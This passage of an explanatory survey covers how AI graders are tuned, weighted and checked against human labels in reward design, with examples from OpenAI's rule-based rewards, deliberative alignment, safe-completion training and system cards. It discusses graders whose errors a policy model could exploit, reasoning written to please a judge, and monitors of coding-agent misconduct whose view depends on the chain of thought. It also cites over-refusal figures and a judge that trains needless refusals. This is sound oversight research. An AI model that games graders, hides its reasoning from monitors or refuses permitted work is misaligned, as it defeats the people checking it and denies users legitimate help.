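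Both methods can improve a grader with few labels, but the gains are often modest. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) used 250 labeled examples to optimize the prompts of graders that judge whether answers are correct. Precision rose by 3.8% on average, and more labels did not reliably increase the gain. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) drew its few-shot examples from only 20 labeled cases. On ten other cases, the grader's agreement with people rose from 0.80 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect. The improvement is plausible but rests on a handful of changed scores. Disagreements about completeness, for example, fell from seven to five.

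A tuned prompt may not make up for a weaker grader. *HALLMARK* (2026) used GEPA and 200 labeled entries to tune a prompt for detecting invented citations with a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The tuned prompt helped, but on 831 held-out entries the larger Claude Opus 4.7 caught far more invented citations with an ordinary prompt, at a similar false-alarm rate. Mu and colleagues similarly found that prompts that worked well with their largest grader worked poorly with the smaller ones, although tuning prompts separately for each size might have narrowed the difference.

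Fox and colleagues give the most detailed account of optimization failing. In their first attempt, they used 79 labeled judgments from 22 consultations to improve a grader's detection of missing facts. With the winning prompt, the grader wrongly flagged 9.1% of the complete notes in that set (two of 22). On new data, it flagged 21.9% of complete notes and 23.0% of notes with omissions, so it could barely distinguish the two.

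A later attempt used separate consultations to find mistakes, choose the winning prompt and run the final test. Fox and colleagues optimized the prompt that checks each fact against a note, and measured how often the grader scored a note with an omission below the complete version. The winning prompt scored 5.2 percentage points higher than the original on the 48 omissions used to choose it, but 2.3 points lower on 131 held-out omissions. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the optimizer had probably selected a prompt that did well by chance. The new prompt was more than five times as long as the original. Fox and colleagues considered its advice good, so reading it would not have revealed the problem.

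Optimization also fits a prompt to the kind of output it was tuned on. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, tested five optimizers on customer-service conversations that people had scored for bias, toxicity and personalization. Each grader scored 500 conversation turns and received the human score after each one. The optimizers revised each grader's prompt up to six times, using only the turns it had already scored. Partway through, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of high-scoring and low-scoring conversations.

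In one version of the experiment, an optimizer that rewrote the scoring rubric had reduced the grader's average error by 58% before the change, compared with the untuned prompt. The error was 12% higher than with the untuned prompt immediately after the change, and 25% lower by the end, after further tuning. Few-shot selection was steadier with another grader, reducing its error by 32% to 40% throughout, but a smaller version of few-shot selection reduced the first grader's error by only 5% to 11%. Kleinkop and colleagues conclude that no optimizer is best for every grader. Their graders received a human score for every turn immediately, whereas a developer with a few hundred labels would have to retune much less often.

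These experiments suggest that optimizers are a reasonable way to improve a rough first prompt. Optimizers don't reduce the need for held-out labels, because they can try far more prompts than a person would and so are more likely to find one that fits the tuning set by luck.

### When the wording of the rules changes

Tuning works because graders are sensitive to wording, but they also respond to differences that shouldn't matter. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two graders with a pair of prompts that had the same meaning. One began "You are an impartial judge", and the other asked the grader to act as "a fair and unbiased evaluator" and gave it step-by-step instructions. Each grader compared answers to ten questions, 20 times per prompt. In 5 of the 20 combinations of grader and question, changing the prompt changed which answer the grader preferred most often. *Rubric Semantics or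 Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of rating scales but kept each level's description. None of the graders tested was fully immune to the change, even after their scores were converted back.

A grader may also change its verdicts too little when the meaning of the criteria changes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 HealthBench conversations and reversed the grading criteria, so that a response that had met a criterion should now fail it. The grader changed its verdict for only 16.8% of Gemma's responses and 32.2% of LLaMA's. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, and the researchers checked them only informally, so some may have been faulty. Even so, the result casts doubt on a main attraction of AI graders, that developers can change the standard by editing text. After changing a rule, a developer should relabel the gold examples it affects and check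 that the grader's verdicts have changed to match.

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) found that converting the rubric into a fixed scoring specification and adjusting the scores afterwards made a grader less sensitive to reordered and reworded criteria. Another way to reduce this unwanted sensitivity is to train the grader on many versions of the rules. In *Reliable to Expressive*, Lim, Choi and Kim (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter safety grader on about 28,000 examples with a fixed rubric and about 27,000 with rubrics that GPT-4.1 had written for individual cases. They started with the fixed rubric alone and gradually introduced the others.

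The grader was tested on 520 human-labeled exchanges about financial risks such as fraud and money laundering. It used three rubrics, which covered whether the response carried out a harmful behavior, whether it broke a stated policy, and whether it would help someone achieve a malicious financial goal. Accuracy across the rubrics ranged from 94.1% to 94.9% for the grader, from 85.2% to 91.4% for the model it was built from, and from 59.6% to 84.2% for Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety classifier. The order of training mattered, because mixing in the varied rubrics from the start produced a wider range of accuracy than using the fixed rubric alone.

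Lim and colleagues interpret the stable accuracy as evidence that their grader follows rubrics. But the correct labels were the same under all three rubrics, so a grader that judged safety without using the rubric could have been just as stable. The training also took about 55,000 labeled examples, far more than a small gold set contains. Developers who expect to revise their rules can test for rubric-following with fewer labels by including gold examples whose correct label depends on which version of a rule the grader receives.

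## Deciding how much each rule counts

A grader that answers twenty questions about an output returns twenty numbers, but reinforcement learning needs a single reward. Developers usually multiply each number by a weight and add the results. They can choose the weights by hand, fit them so that the total ranks outputs as the written policy requires, or fit them so that the total matches people's overall ratings. OpenAI fitted the weights in its rule-based rewards to rankings from the written policy, not to the 518 gold labels.

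### Points assigned by hand

OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), a tutorial for developers, contains a simple example. A model reads a description of a patient and names the most likely outcome. Two short programs, neither of them an AI grader, then compare its answer with a reference answer. One measures how similar the wording is, and the other checks for an exact match:

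reward = 0.85 × similarity + 0.15 × exact match

The answer "enveloped double stranded linear dna virus" scores 0.85 against the reference "double-stranded, enveloped dna virus", because it earns full marks for similarity and none for an exact match. But "hypopituitarism" scores 0.48 when the correct answer is "pituitary adenoma", a different condition with a similar name. More weight on the exact match would lower that score, but it would also lower the score of the correct virus answer. Changing the weights can trade one kind of error for another, but the similarity measure still won't account for medical meaning.

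Recent work on reinforcement learning uses longer lists of criteria, called rubrics, with points for each criterion. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites HealthBench as a case where the rubric's designers set the weights. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two common schemes, one with a fixed weight for each type of criterion, such as "hard" or "soft", and one with a separate weight for every criterion. Language models can also write the criteria and assign the points. The generated rubrics in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) contain 75,251 weighted items, of which 21.9% have negative weights that penalize errors or omissions.

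A weighted sum lets an output make up for a serious failure with several small successes, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls compensation. In an example from *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), every criterion counts equally, so a response that names the wrong capital of France but has a heading and a friendly closing outscores one that correctly says Paris. The essential criterion needs more weight than all the minor ones together to prevent this. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) is stricter and sets the reward to zero if an output fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two.

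Compensation also encourages padding, since rubrics tend to list many things an answer should include and few it should avoid. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) therefore asks the grader to increase the weight of each "avoid" item until breaking it lowers the score by at least as much as adding more content could raise it.

Language models seem to weight criteria more reliably when they compare them two at a time. Yang and colleagues tested this on pairs of responses with known preferences. With equal weights, the preferred response received the higher total score 77.1% of the time on one benchmark and 74.0% on another. When GPT-4.1 assigned weights to the whole rubric at once, accuracy was 77.8% and 73.1%. When it compared the criteria in pairs and the researchers calculated weights from its choices, accuracy rose to 79.5% and 76.9%. The researchers chose two settings of their method separately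 for each benchmark, which may have inflated its results. The method also requires 380 comparisons for a rubric with 20 criteria, because the model judges every pair in both orders.

A rule's influence on the reward may differ from the weight developers give it. Fan and colleagues show that a rule's influence is its weight multiplied by the gap between the grader's average score for outputs that satisfy the rule and for outputs that don't. Suppose one rule is worth 2 points but is hard to judge, and the grader's average probabilities are 0.6 for outputs that satisfy it and 0.4 for the rest. Another rule is worth 1 point but is easy to judge, with averages of 0.95 and 0.05. The hard rule changes the reward by 2 × 0.2, or 0.4, and the easy rule changes it by 1 × 0.9, or 0.9, which is more than twice as much.

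Fan and colleagues also compared a benchmark's official weights with equal weights. The official weights ranked whole groups of responses correctly more often in four of ten tests, less often in four and equally often in two. However, the comparison favored equal weights because the "correct" ranking was based on how many criteria each response met. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the grader's answers fixed, changed only how they were combined, and found no consistent improvement. It concludes that the design of the criteria probably matters more.

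### Weights fitted to the written policy

Mu and colleagues wrote rules for which completions should rank above others and let an optimizer find weights that produce those rankings. For a completion *c* to a prompt *p*, the total reward is:

R_total(p, c) = R_RM(p, c) + w₁φ₁(p, c) + w₂φ₂(p, c) + … + w_Nφ_N(p, c)

R_RM is the score from the helpfulness reward model. Each φ is a feature, a number that describes the completion, and each w is that feature's weight. Most features are the grader's probabilities for single propositions. Another five are the probabilities that the completion is ideal, acceptable but flawed in style, unacceptable, illogical, or disallowed. The researchers calculate these five by multiplying the probabilities of the relevant propositions, then scaling the results to add up to 1. Hard refusals have 20 features, soft refusals have 23, and requests that the model should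 answer have 18.

The researchers fitted the weights to synthetic comparisons. They took about 6,700 prompts and had a model write four completions for each. If a prompt asked for malware, the four would be a perfect refusal, two refusals with faults such as scolding, and a reply that supplies the malware. The written policy determines how the four should rank, so nobody has to label them. The 518 gold labels affect the weights only indirectly, because the researchers used them to tune the grader prompts.

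The optimizer reduces a quantity called the hinge loss. For each pair in which completion *a* should rank above completion *b*, the loss is:

loss = max(0, 1 + R_total(p, b) − R_total(p, a))

The loss is zero only when the better completion scores at least 1 point higher than the other. The optimizer adjusts the weights to minimize the average loss over all pairs.

For example, suppose *a* is a brief, polite refusal and *b* is a refusal that lectures the user. The reward model gives *a* 0.2 and *b* 0.9, perhaps because it favors longer replies. The grader's probability that the reply contains an apology is 0.9 for *a* and 0.4 for *b*, and its probability that the reply is judgmental is 0.1 for *a* and 0.9 for *b*. With these two features, three sets of weights give the following results:

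| Weight on apology | Weight on judgmental language | Reward for *a* | Reward for *b* | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 1.05 |
| 0.8 | −1.0 | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | −1.5 | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0 |

In the top row, the reward for *a* is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.60, and the lecture still gets the higher reward. The weights in the middle row rank the pair correctly, but the lead is only 0.5, so the optimizer keeps adjusting them. In the bottom row, the lead reaches 1 and the pair no longer contributes to the loss.

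Since the reward model's score is part of the sum, the fitted weights compensate for that model's preferences. They also compensate for a grader that is more confident about some propositions than others. A developer who replaces the reward model or the grader should therefore fit the weights again. Fitting them took Mu and colleagues a couple of minutes on a laptop. Fan and colleagues fitted weights with a similar loss, and these beat equal weights in nine of their ten tests.

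### What the experiments on RBR's weights found

Mu and colleagues measured how often a flawed completion received a higher total reward than the ideal one, using synthetic completions for 880 prompts held out from the fitting.

| Ranking errors (%) | Extra small grader | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hard refusal** | 5.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| **Soft refusal** | 23.2 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
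| **Comply** | 32.7 | 17.3 | 5.4 | 1.5 |

Even the smallest grader, whose yes-or-no answers were worse than guessing on average, made few ranking errors on hard refusals. Its probabilities likely still differed between good and bad refusals, and the fitted weights could use those differences even when the answers were wrong. For requests the model should answer, the weights could not make up for a weak grader.

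These error rates are probably lower than they would be on the policy model's own outputs. When generating the completions, the researchers used their graders and other filters to check that each one had the intended traits, and resampled those that failed. This would have removed many of the completions that the grader misread.

The researchers used far more data than they needed to fit the weights. About 300 prompts per category, each with four completions, were enough for a low error rate. They also tried setting the weights by hand, using only the five classes: 1 for ideal, 1/3 for acceptable but flawed, −1/3 for both unacceptable and illogical, and −1 for disallowed. They then trained another model with these weights multiplied by 10.

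| Results after training (%) | Fitted weights | Hand-set weights | Hand-set weights × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Responses without disallowed content** | 94.5 | 96.2 | 98.6 |
| **Acceptable requests not refused** | 93.7 | 90.3 | 87.7 |
| **F1 score, combining the two rows above** | 94.1 | 93.1 | 92.9 |
| **Hard refusals in the ideal style** | 76.7 | 2.9 | 67.5 |

Mu and colleagues' table appears to swap the headings for disallowed content and refusals, since the figures otherwise contradict their text. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so a low value on either pulls it down. The differences in F1 could be due to chance, but the difference in style is too large for that. The smaller hand-set weights were probably too small to outweigh the reward model's higher scores for other kinds of refusal. Multiplying them by 10 largely solved that problem but made the model refuse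 acceptable requests more often. Choosing weights by hand therefore includes choosing their overall size relative to the reward model's score, which is difficult without testing.

People still make the decisions behind the weights. For example, they decide that judgmental language makes a refusal unacceptable, while citing a safety policy is only a flaw in style. They also choose the propositions used as features, so if none covers sarcasm, the optimizer has no weight for penalizing it directly. The test on the 880 prompts treats the ranking rules as correct, so it can't reveal a bad rule or a missing proposition.

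Human evaluation of the trained model is a better check on those decisions. Members of the research team judged responses without knowing which model wrote them. They found that the large model trained with rule-based rewards produced disallowed content in 2.7% of its responses and refused 3.0% of acceptable requests. A model trained on human safety comparisons produced no disallowed content but refused 15.3% of acceptable requests. Since the evaluators belonged to the team that developed the method, they were unlikely to question the policy itself.

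Mu and colleagues also tried training a reward model on only 518 human-labeled completions. The medium-sized policy model had an F1 score of 81.5 with this reward model, compared with 85.7 with all the human safety data and 94.1 with rule-based rewards. The comparison is rough because different people labeled the two sets of 518, but it suggests that a few hundred labels are more useful for tuning a grader than for training a reward model on when to refuse.

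### Weights fitted to human ratings

Rankings from a written policy work when developers can say which of two outputs is better. If they don't know how much users care about conciseness compared with good citations, they can collect overall ratings from people and fit the weights to those ratings.

In *LLM-Rubric*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network to predict people's satisfaction ratings of technical support conversations from an AI grader's answers. The grader, GPT-3.5, answered eight specific questions about each conversation and one about the user's overall satisfaction. They trained the network on 741 sets of human ratings, covering 250 synthetic conversations, and tested it on 223 conversations with real users.

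On a scale from 1 to 4, the grader's own satisfaction rating had a typical error of 0.90 points, worse than predicting the average human rating every time (0.82). Adjusting that rating to match human ratings reduced the error to 0.78, and adding the eight specific questions reduced it to 0.42. Part of this improvement came from the network learning how each rater used the scale, and without that information the error was 0.60. A developer who wants one reward for everyone can't use this information in the same way and has to decide whose ratings to predict.

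A fitted weight does not measure how important a criterion is. The grader's answers about conciseness had almost no correlation with people's answers to the same question, yet removing them raised the error from 0.42 to 0.53. The network was probably using them as a clue to something else. Removing the question about redundancy made almost no difference, perhaps because the other questions captured the same information, but users may still dislike repetition.

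*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used fewer labels. Its system has a language model write candidate criteria, adds some existing measures of text quality, and narrows the list to 30. It then fits weights to human ratings and keeps the five criteria with the largest weights. The researchers measured how closely the system's ranking of outputs agreed with people's, with 1 as a perfect match. With Qwen3-32B as the grader and 57 ratings of product descriptions for training, agreement was 0.38, compared with 0.27 when the grader gave one overall rating. For the helpfulness of chatbot replies, agreement rose only from 0.33 to 0.34. With GPT-4o-mini and 37 ratings of travel plans, it fell from 0.20 to −0.03. On the three datasets large enough to test, the gains leveled off at about 80 ratings.

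### How many labels each weight needs

A common rule of thumb in regression is to have 10 to 20 labels for each weight. Eighty ratings for five weights is 16 per weight, but Ryan and colleagues chose their five criteria from 30, which leaves fewer than three ratings per candidate. With so few, some criteria will match the ratings by luck. In a test on an airline service agent, the researchers had 200 scored attempts, but these covered only 25 tasks. The regression gave negative weights to two of the five criteria it selected, although the system had written them to describe good performance. A final filter removed both criteria.

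The total number of labels also matters less than the number that are informative about each rule. If only four of 80 outputs contain a threat, the weight on threatening language depends almost entirely on those four. Mu and colleagues could generate as many examples of each fault as they needed, and their rankings had none of the inconsistency of human ratings. Fitting 20 weights to human ratings would take perhaps 200 to 400 labels, in addition to the held-out ones. With a few hundred labels in total, it is usually better to take the weights from a written policy or fit only a handful of them.

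Estimating the separate weights of two rules takes more labels when the rules are correlated. If their correlation is *r*, it takes about 1 / (1 − r²) times as many labels to reach the same precision as with uncorrelated rules. For a correlation of 0.9, that is more than five times as many.

Suppose that every insulting reply in the labeled set is also judgmental, and vice versa. Weights of −1 on each rule would fit the ratings as well as −3 on judgmental language and +1 on insults, since both give a total of −2. But if the policy model later insults a user without being judgmental, the second set of weights rewards that reply, however well it fit the labeled set.

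Several methods reduce this risk. Mu and colleagues used weight decay, which penalizes large weights and so favors weights of −1 and −1 over −3 and +1. Ryan and colleagues used a form of regression that bases each weight on how that criterion alone varies with the ratings. With this method, an overlapping criterion can't reverse the sign of another's weight, but two near-duplicates count almost twice. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) calculates weights from the correlations among the criteria, without human ratings. When Yang and colleagues tested this approach on a benchmark of research questions, accuracy rose from 58.3% with equal weights to 61.0%. If the policy treats two overlapping faults alike, a developer can also merge them into one proposition, which leaves one fewer weight to fit.

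## Graders that read the whole policy: deliberative alignment and safe-completion training

In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024, a grader reads the policy for one category of request and judges the whole answer against it. Safe-completion training, which followed in August 2025, uses a similar grader but a different reward. Neither method uses separate propositions or fitted weights, so developers no longer have to tune 21 prompts or balance 20 weights, but more depends on how one model interprets a long text. Most of the human checks OpenAI has described test the finished policy model, and only a few test a grader.

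### How deliberative alignment works

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) presents the method as a solution to a weakness of learning from labels. A model that sees only examples of good and bad answers has to work out the rules behind them. Even in Constitutional AI, by OpenAI's account, the written principles served only to produce training labels. Deliberative alignment teaches the policy model the text of the rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers. This reasoning is called a chain of thought, and the model writes it out before its final answer. The training has five steps:

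1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. OpenAI takes prompts sorted into safety categories and adds the specification for that category to the instructions the model receives. The model then writes a chain of thought and an answer.
3. A judge, which is a grader with access to the same specification, scores the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones.
4. OpenAI removes the specification from the remaining examples and fine-tunes the model on them, so the model learns to recall the rules without seeing them.
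5. During reinforcement learning, the same judge scores the model's answers against the specification, and these scores form part of the reward.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user writes in a simple letter-substitution cipher to ask for an untraceable way to pay for a pornographic website so that the police can't find them. OpenAI's o1 model decodes the message in its chain of thought, recalls the rule against helping people break the law, and refuses in one sentence. To grade that refusal correctly, the judge has to decode the message too, because refusing would be wrong if the request were harmless. A person labeling the example for a gold set would also need the decoded text.

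According to Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec*, OpenAI selects among chains of thought for fine-tuning but not during reinforcement learning. A model rewarded for its reasoning might learn to write whatever the judge approves of, even if that isn't how it reached its answer.

### What OpenAI has said about checking the judge

OpenAI says that deliberative alignment needs no human-labeled completions. That claim is about training data, so a developer could still use a gold set to test the judge. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention a gold set or report how often the judge agreed with people, so it's unclear from the announcement whether OpenAI ran such a test.

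*On Deliberative Alignment*, a commentary on the method, describes checking outputs against human evaluations outside the training loop. This could find bad answers from the trained model, but it would measure the judge's accuracy only if someone compared the judge's verdicts with human verdicts on the same answers.

There is a reasonable argument for trusting the judge with little human checking. Astral Codex Ten points out that a model that can pass college-level math tests can surely read and interpret a set of rules. On this view, training only has to make the model follow rules it already understands. The argument is strongest for clear rules and weakest for ambiguous ones, which a capable model can still interpret in a way the policy's writers didn't intend.

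Using the same judge for filtering and for rewards makes such a misreading harder to notice. Suppose a policy allows general information about the symptoms of a poisoning but forbids advice on doses, and the judge treats any discussion of poison as a violation. In step 3 the judge rejects the correct answers, so the model learns from refusals. In step 5 the judge rewards more refusals, and the training scores look excellent. *On Deliberative Alignment* warns that a mistake in the initial setup can grow like this because the training loop contains no human feedback. Thirty labeled answers about symptoms would probably reveal the mistake before training began.

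Outside benchmarks can catch some of these errors. OpenAI found that o1 was better than GPT-4o at refusing malicious prompts from the StrongREJECT benchmark and at answering harmless ones from XSTest. A judge that treated most sensitive topics as forbidden would probably have produced a model that did badly on XSTest. But these benchmarks test broad ideas of harmful and harmless requests, so a model could do well on both and still get the finer points of OpenAI's policy wrong.

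Labelers building a gold set for a judge of this kind would make one decision about each answer, instead of up to twenty for rule-based rewards. This takes less time but requires them to know the policy well. Each safety category has its own specification, so accuracy on hate speech is weak evidence of accuracy on privacy. If a developer divided 300 labels evenly among ten categories, each would get only 30, perhaps half of them violations.

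### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, identified a problem with teaching models when to refuse. OpenAI's o3 gave detailed instructions when they asked a technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance, but refused when they asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious words. The model was responding to the user's apparent intent, although the danger lay in the instructions.

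Safe-completion training judges the output instead. It keeps the fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment but teaches the model to choose among a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. During reinforcement learning, one grader scores safety and another scores helpfulness. Both see only the prompt and the final answer, and the reward is the product of their scores:

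reward = helpfulness × safety

Each score runs from 0 to 1. An answer that fully complies with the policy gets a safety score of 1, a severe or definite violation gets 0, and a borderline one gets something in between. An answer can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked or by serving the user's underlying goals in another way, for example with useful alternatives or a well-explained refusal. With invented scores, four answers to a risky request might compare as follows:

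| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full instructions** | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| **General explanation with one detail too many** | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| **General explanation with safe alternatives** | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| **Bare refusal** | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Because the scores are multiplied, an answer with a safety score of 0 gets a reward of 0 however helpful it is, whereas a weighted sum would let helpfulness compensate. Multiplication also means that the safety grader's mistakes inflate the reward most when an unsafe answer is detailed and useful. If the grader gave the full instructions a safety score of 1, their reward would rise from 0 to 1, the highest in the table.

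How many such mistakes training can tolerate depends on what other answers the policy model could give. Suppose the grader misses the violation in a share *m* of answers like the full instructions, so that their average reward is *m*. These answers would earn more than a bare refusal if *m* exceeded 0.1, but more than the safe explanation only if *m* exceeded 0.6. A policy model that has learned to give helpful safe answers therefore has less to gain from the grader's misses. An overall miss rate can hide one kind of answer whose violations the grader almost always misses, so a gold set for the safety grader should include unsafe answers that are detailed, polite and useful.

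OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behavior. Under the old policy, the model refused if a prompt sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or came too close to doing so. The new policy is based on whether the response would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, the model may give an overview of common car theft methods, but not detailed guidance. Labelers can often apply the old policy by reading only the prompt, but to apply the new one they must estimate how much a particular answer would help a criminal, which may take expert knowledge. Gold labels made under the old policy would also need review, since some answers it prohibited are now correct.

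### What the human reviewers of GPT-5 tested

To evaluate safe completions, Yuan and colleagues first used AI graders to assess answers from o3 and GPT-5 Thinking to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. Each model answered every prompt four times. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points when the user's intent was unclear and by 10 points when it was malicious. Because the two models differ in many ways besides safety training, they also trained a smaller pair of models that differed only in that training.

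To validate these results, the researchers drew 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior at random from the same pool and recruited outside reviewers with a good record on knowledge work. Three to five reviewers independently judged each pair of answers, which appeared in random order without the models' names. They rated each answer's safety on a four-point scale and chose the more helpful answer or declared a tie. The researchers then reduced the safety ratings to safe or unsafe.

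| | Average share rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| **Smaller model, refusal training** | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| **Smaller model, safe completions** | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| **o3, refusal training** | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| **GPT-5 Thinking, safe completions** | 0.90 | 0.56 |

These results are good evidence about the trained models because the reviewers who preferred the new models had no connection to the AI graders. Safe-completion training rewards a model for its scores from those graders, so a model that had only learned to exploit their errors might appear to have improved in a test that used only AI graders.

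The results are much weaker evidence about the graders. Suppose the reviewers mark 10 of 100 answers from GPT-5 as unsafe and 15 of 100 from o3, and a grader marks the same numbers. If the grader and reviewers marked the same answers, the grader's sensitivity is 100%. If they marked completely different ones, its sensitivity is zero, although the averages still match. They would still agree on 80 of the GPT-5 answers and 70 of the o3 answers, because both mark most answers as safe. The averages hide these errors because each false alarm offsets a miss, but the errors don't offset each other when the grader is used in training.

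Agreement on which model is safer is even easier to reach, since it requires only that both sets of averages put the models in the same order. To measure case-by-case agreement, the researchers would have to compare each human rating with the grader's verdict on the same answer. They could then see whether the grader misses a particular kind of violation, such as troubleshooting advice that looks harmless by itself.

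The reviewers also answered a different question from the grader's. The researchers deliberately withheld OpenAI's policy from them and asked them to rate the risk of enabling harm by their own standards. Under the policy, a model should refuse a user who says they want to blow up a building, even if they ask only for general information that would otherwise be allowed. If the model supplies that information, a reviewer could reasonably rate the answer safe because it doesn't enable harm, while an accurate grader should mark it as a violation. This disagreement would not be a grader error. A reviewer and a grader could also agree on a verdict that contradicts the policy.

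Reviewers who haven't read the policy can test whether it matches public ideas of safety, which a gold set usually can't do. To test both the policy and the grader, a developer could have one group label a sample of answers using the policy and another group label the same sample without it. Differences between the two groups would point to disputed rules, while differences between the grader and the group that used the policy would point to grading errors.

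### Clinicians and sensitive conversations

OpenAI published a more specialized review in October 2025, after updating GPT-5 to respond better to users in distress. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company reported that psychiatrists and psychologists had reviewed more than 1,800 responses. It published their results alongside scores from its automated evaluations:

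| | Responses reviewed by clinicians | Reduction in undesired responses from GPT-4o to new GPT-5, by clinicians | August GPT-5 compliant, by grader | October GPT-5 compliant, by grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms** | 677 | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| **Self-harm and suicide** | 630 | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| **Emotional reliance on AI** | 507 | 42% | 50% | 97% |

The clinicians' ratings and the graders' scores both showed an improvement, but the clinicians' ratings were relative to GPT-4o, while the graders' scores were relative to an earlier GPT-5. The clinicians' figures therefore can't confirm that 92% or 97% of the new model's responses were compliant. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the graders' scores to three decimal places, such as 0.976 for emotional reliance, but no accuracy figure for the graders. OpenAI used the same policy graders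 to score its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, so a grader mistake could affect both sets of results.

The clinicians agreed with one another on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, which limits what any gold set could show in this area. A grader that matched an individual clinician 75% of the time would do about as well as another clinician, and a much higher figure would require labels that the clinicians had first discussed and settled. Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, would be about 0.42 to 0.54 if clinicians marked half the responses as undesirable, and about 0.09 to 0.28 if they marked only a fifth.

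### Human checks in the 2026 system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026), the safety report published with the model, directly compares a grader with human labels, although this grader monitors coding agents and doesn't score chat answers. It rates the severity of each agent's conduct from 0 to 4, and people mainly review the cases it rates 3 or 4.

OpenAI staff labeled 21 real transcripts from internal use as severity 3. They ran the monitor ten times on each, and it gave a rating of 3 or above in 97.6% of the runs (205 of 210). Repeated runs show how consistent the monitor is, but the test still covers only 21 transcripts. Even if the monitor had caught all 21 every time, its true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 87%. The 97.6% figure would also be too high if the labelers had found the transcripts through the monitor's own flags, because they would never have seen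 the cases it missed.

The monitor did worse on 63 transcripts that people considered borderline cases of severity 3. It rated them 3 or above, the level that normally leads to human review, only 69% of the time. It rated them at least 2 in 98.2% of runs, which suggests that it detected the misconduct but underrated its severity. OpenAI also tested the monitor on unfamiliar kinds of misconduct by removing the relevant category from its prompt. The monitor still rated 95% of the severity 3 cases at 2 or above, but fewer than half at 3. OpenAI is developing further stages of monitoring that would escalate unusual cases with lower ratings.

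The same card shows how people can discover a grading problem without a gold set. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on the hate evaluation, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate text containing disallowed content, which its policy permits models to translate. Staff investigated because the score had fallen, and they would have had less reason to do so if the grader had raised the score by approving hateful answers. Random checks of both flagged and unflagged answers can find either kind of mistake.

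Another evaluation tests for harmful stereotypes in answers to users with typically male or female names, and OpenAI uses GPT-4o as the grader. The card describes GPT-4o's ratings as consistent with human ratings but gives no figure. "Consistent" could mean that the averages were similar or that people and GPT-4o agreed about individual answers, and only the second would show how accurate GPT-4o is on a given answer.

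Graders are harder to check when violations are rare. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI had the new model respond to a sample of past ChatGPT conversations and labeled the answers automatically. It estimated that graders would find harassment violations in about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns, and cautioned that such labels may be imprecise for rare behaviors. A grader that wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 acceptable answers would produce about 100 false flags per 100,000, more than ten times the reported rate.

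To show directly that false alarms were rarer than 8.6 in 100,000, people would have to label about 35,000 acceptable answers and find that the grader had flagged none of them. Labeling a few hundred of the flagged answers and reporting how many were real violations would take far less work. OpenAI mainly used the estimates to compare GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.5, and false alarms would partly cancel out if they were equally common for both models.

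OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses "safe completion rate" as its main safety measure, which is the share of cases in which the model's response and actions comply with policy. It also includes results from a monitor for coding agents similar to the one in the GPT-5.5 card. On 54,218 simulated tasks, the monitor flagged GPT-6 Astra 34 times at severity 3 or above, compared with 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says every severity 4 flag to date outside synthetic tests has been a false alarm.

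The fall from 73 flags to 34 probably reflects better behavior, since Astra also did better in several other alignment tests. But the monitor relies on the model's chain of thought, and OpenAI found less incriminating information in Astra's than in its predecessor's. The monitor might therefore catch a smaller share of Astra's severe cases, even though it caught nearly all of those in 21 transcripts from earlier models. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change, so scores from different cards are generally not comparable. The same applies to accuracy figures for its graders.

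## Measuring whether the grader is accurate enough

In the 500-label example, people judged 20 of the 200 held-out responses unsafe. Suppose the grader flags 18 of those 20 and clears 176 of the 180 safe ones, so its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 97.8%. A different 200 responses from the same pool would have given somewhat different figures, so the developer needs to know how far these estimates could be from the grader's true rates.

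### What 200 labels can establish

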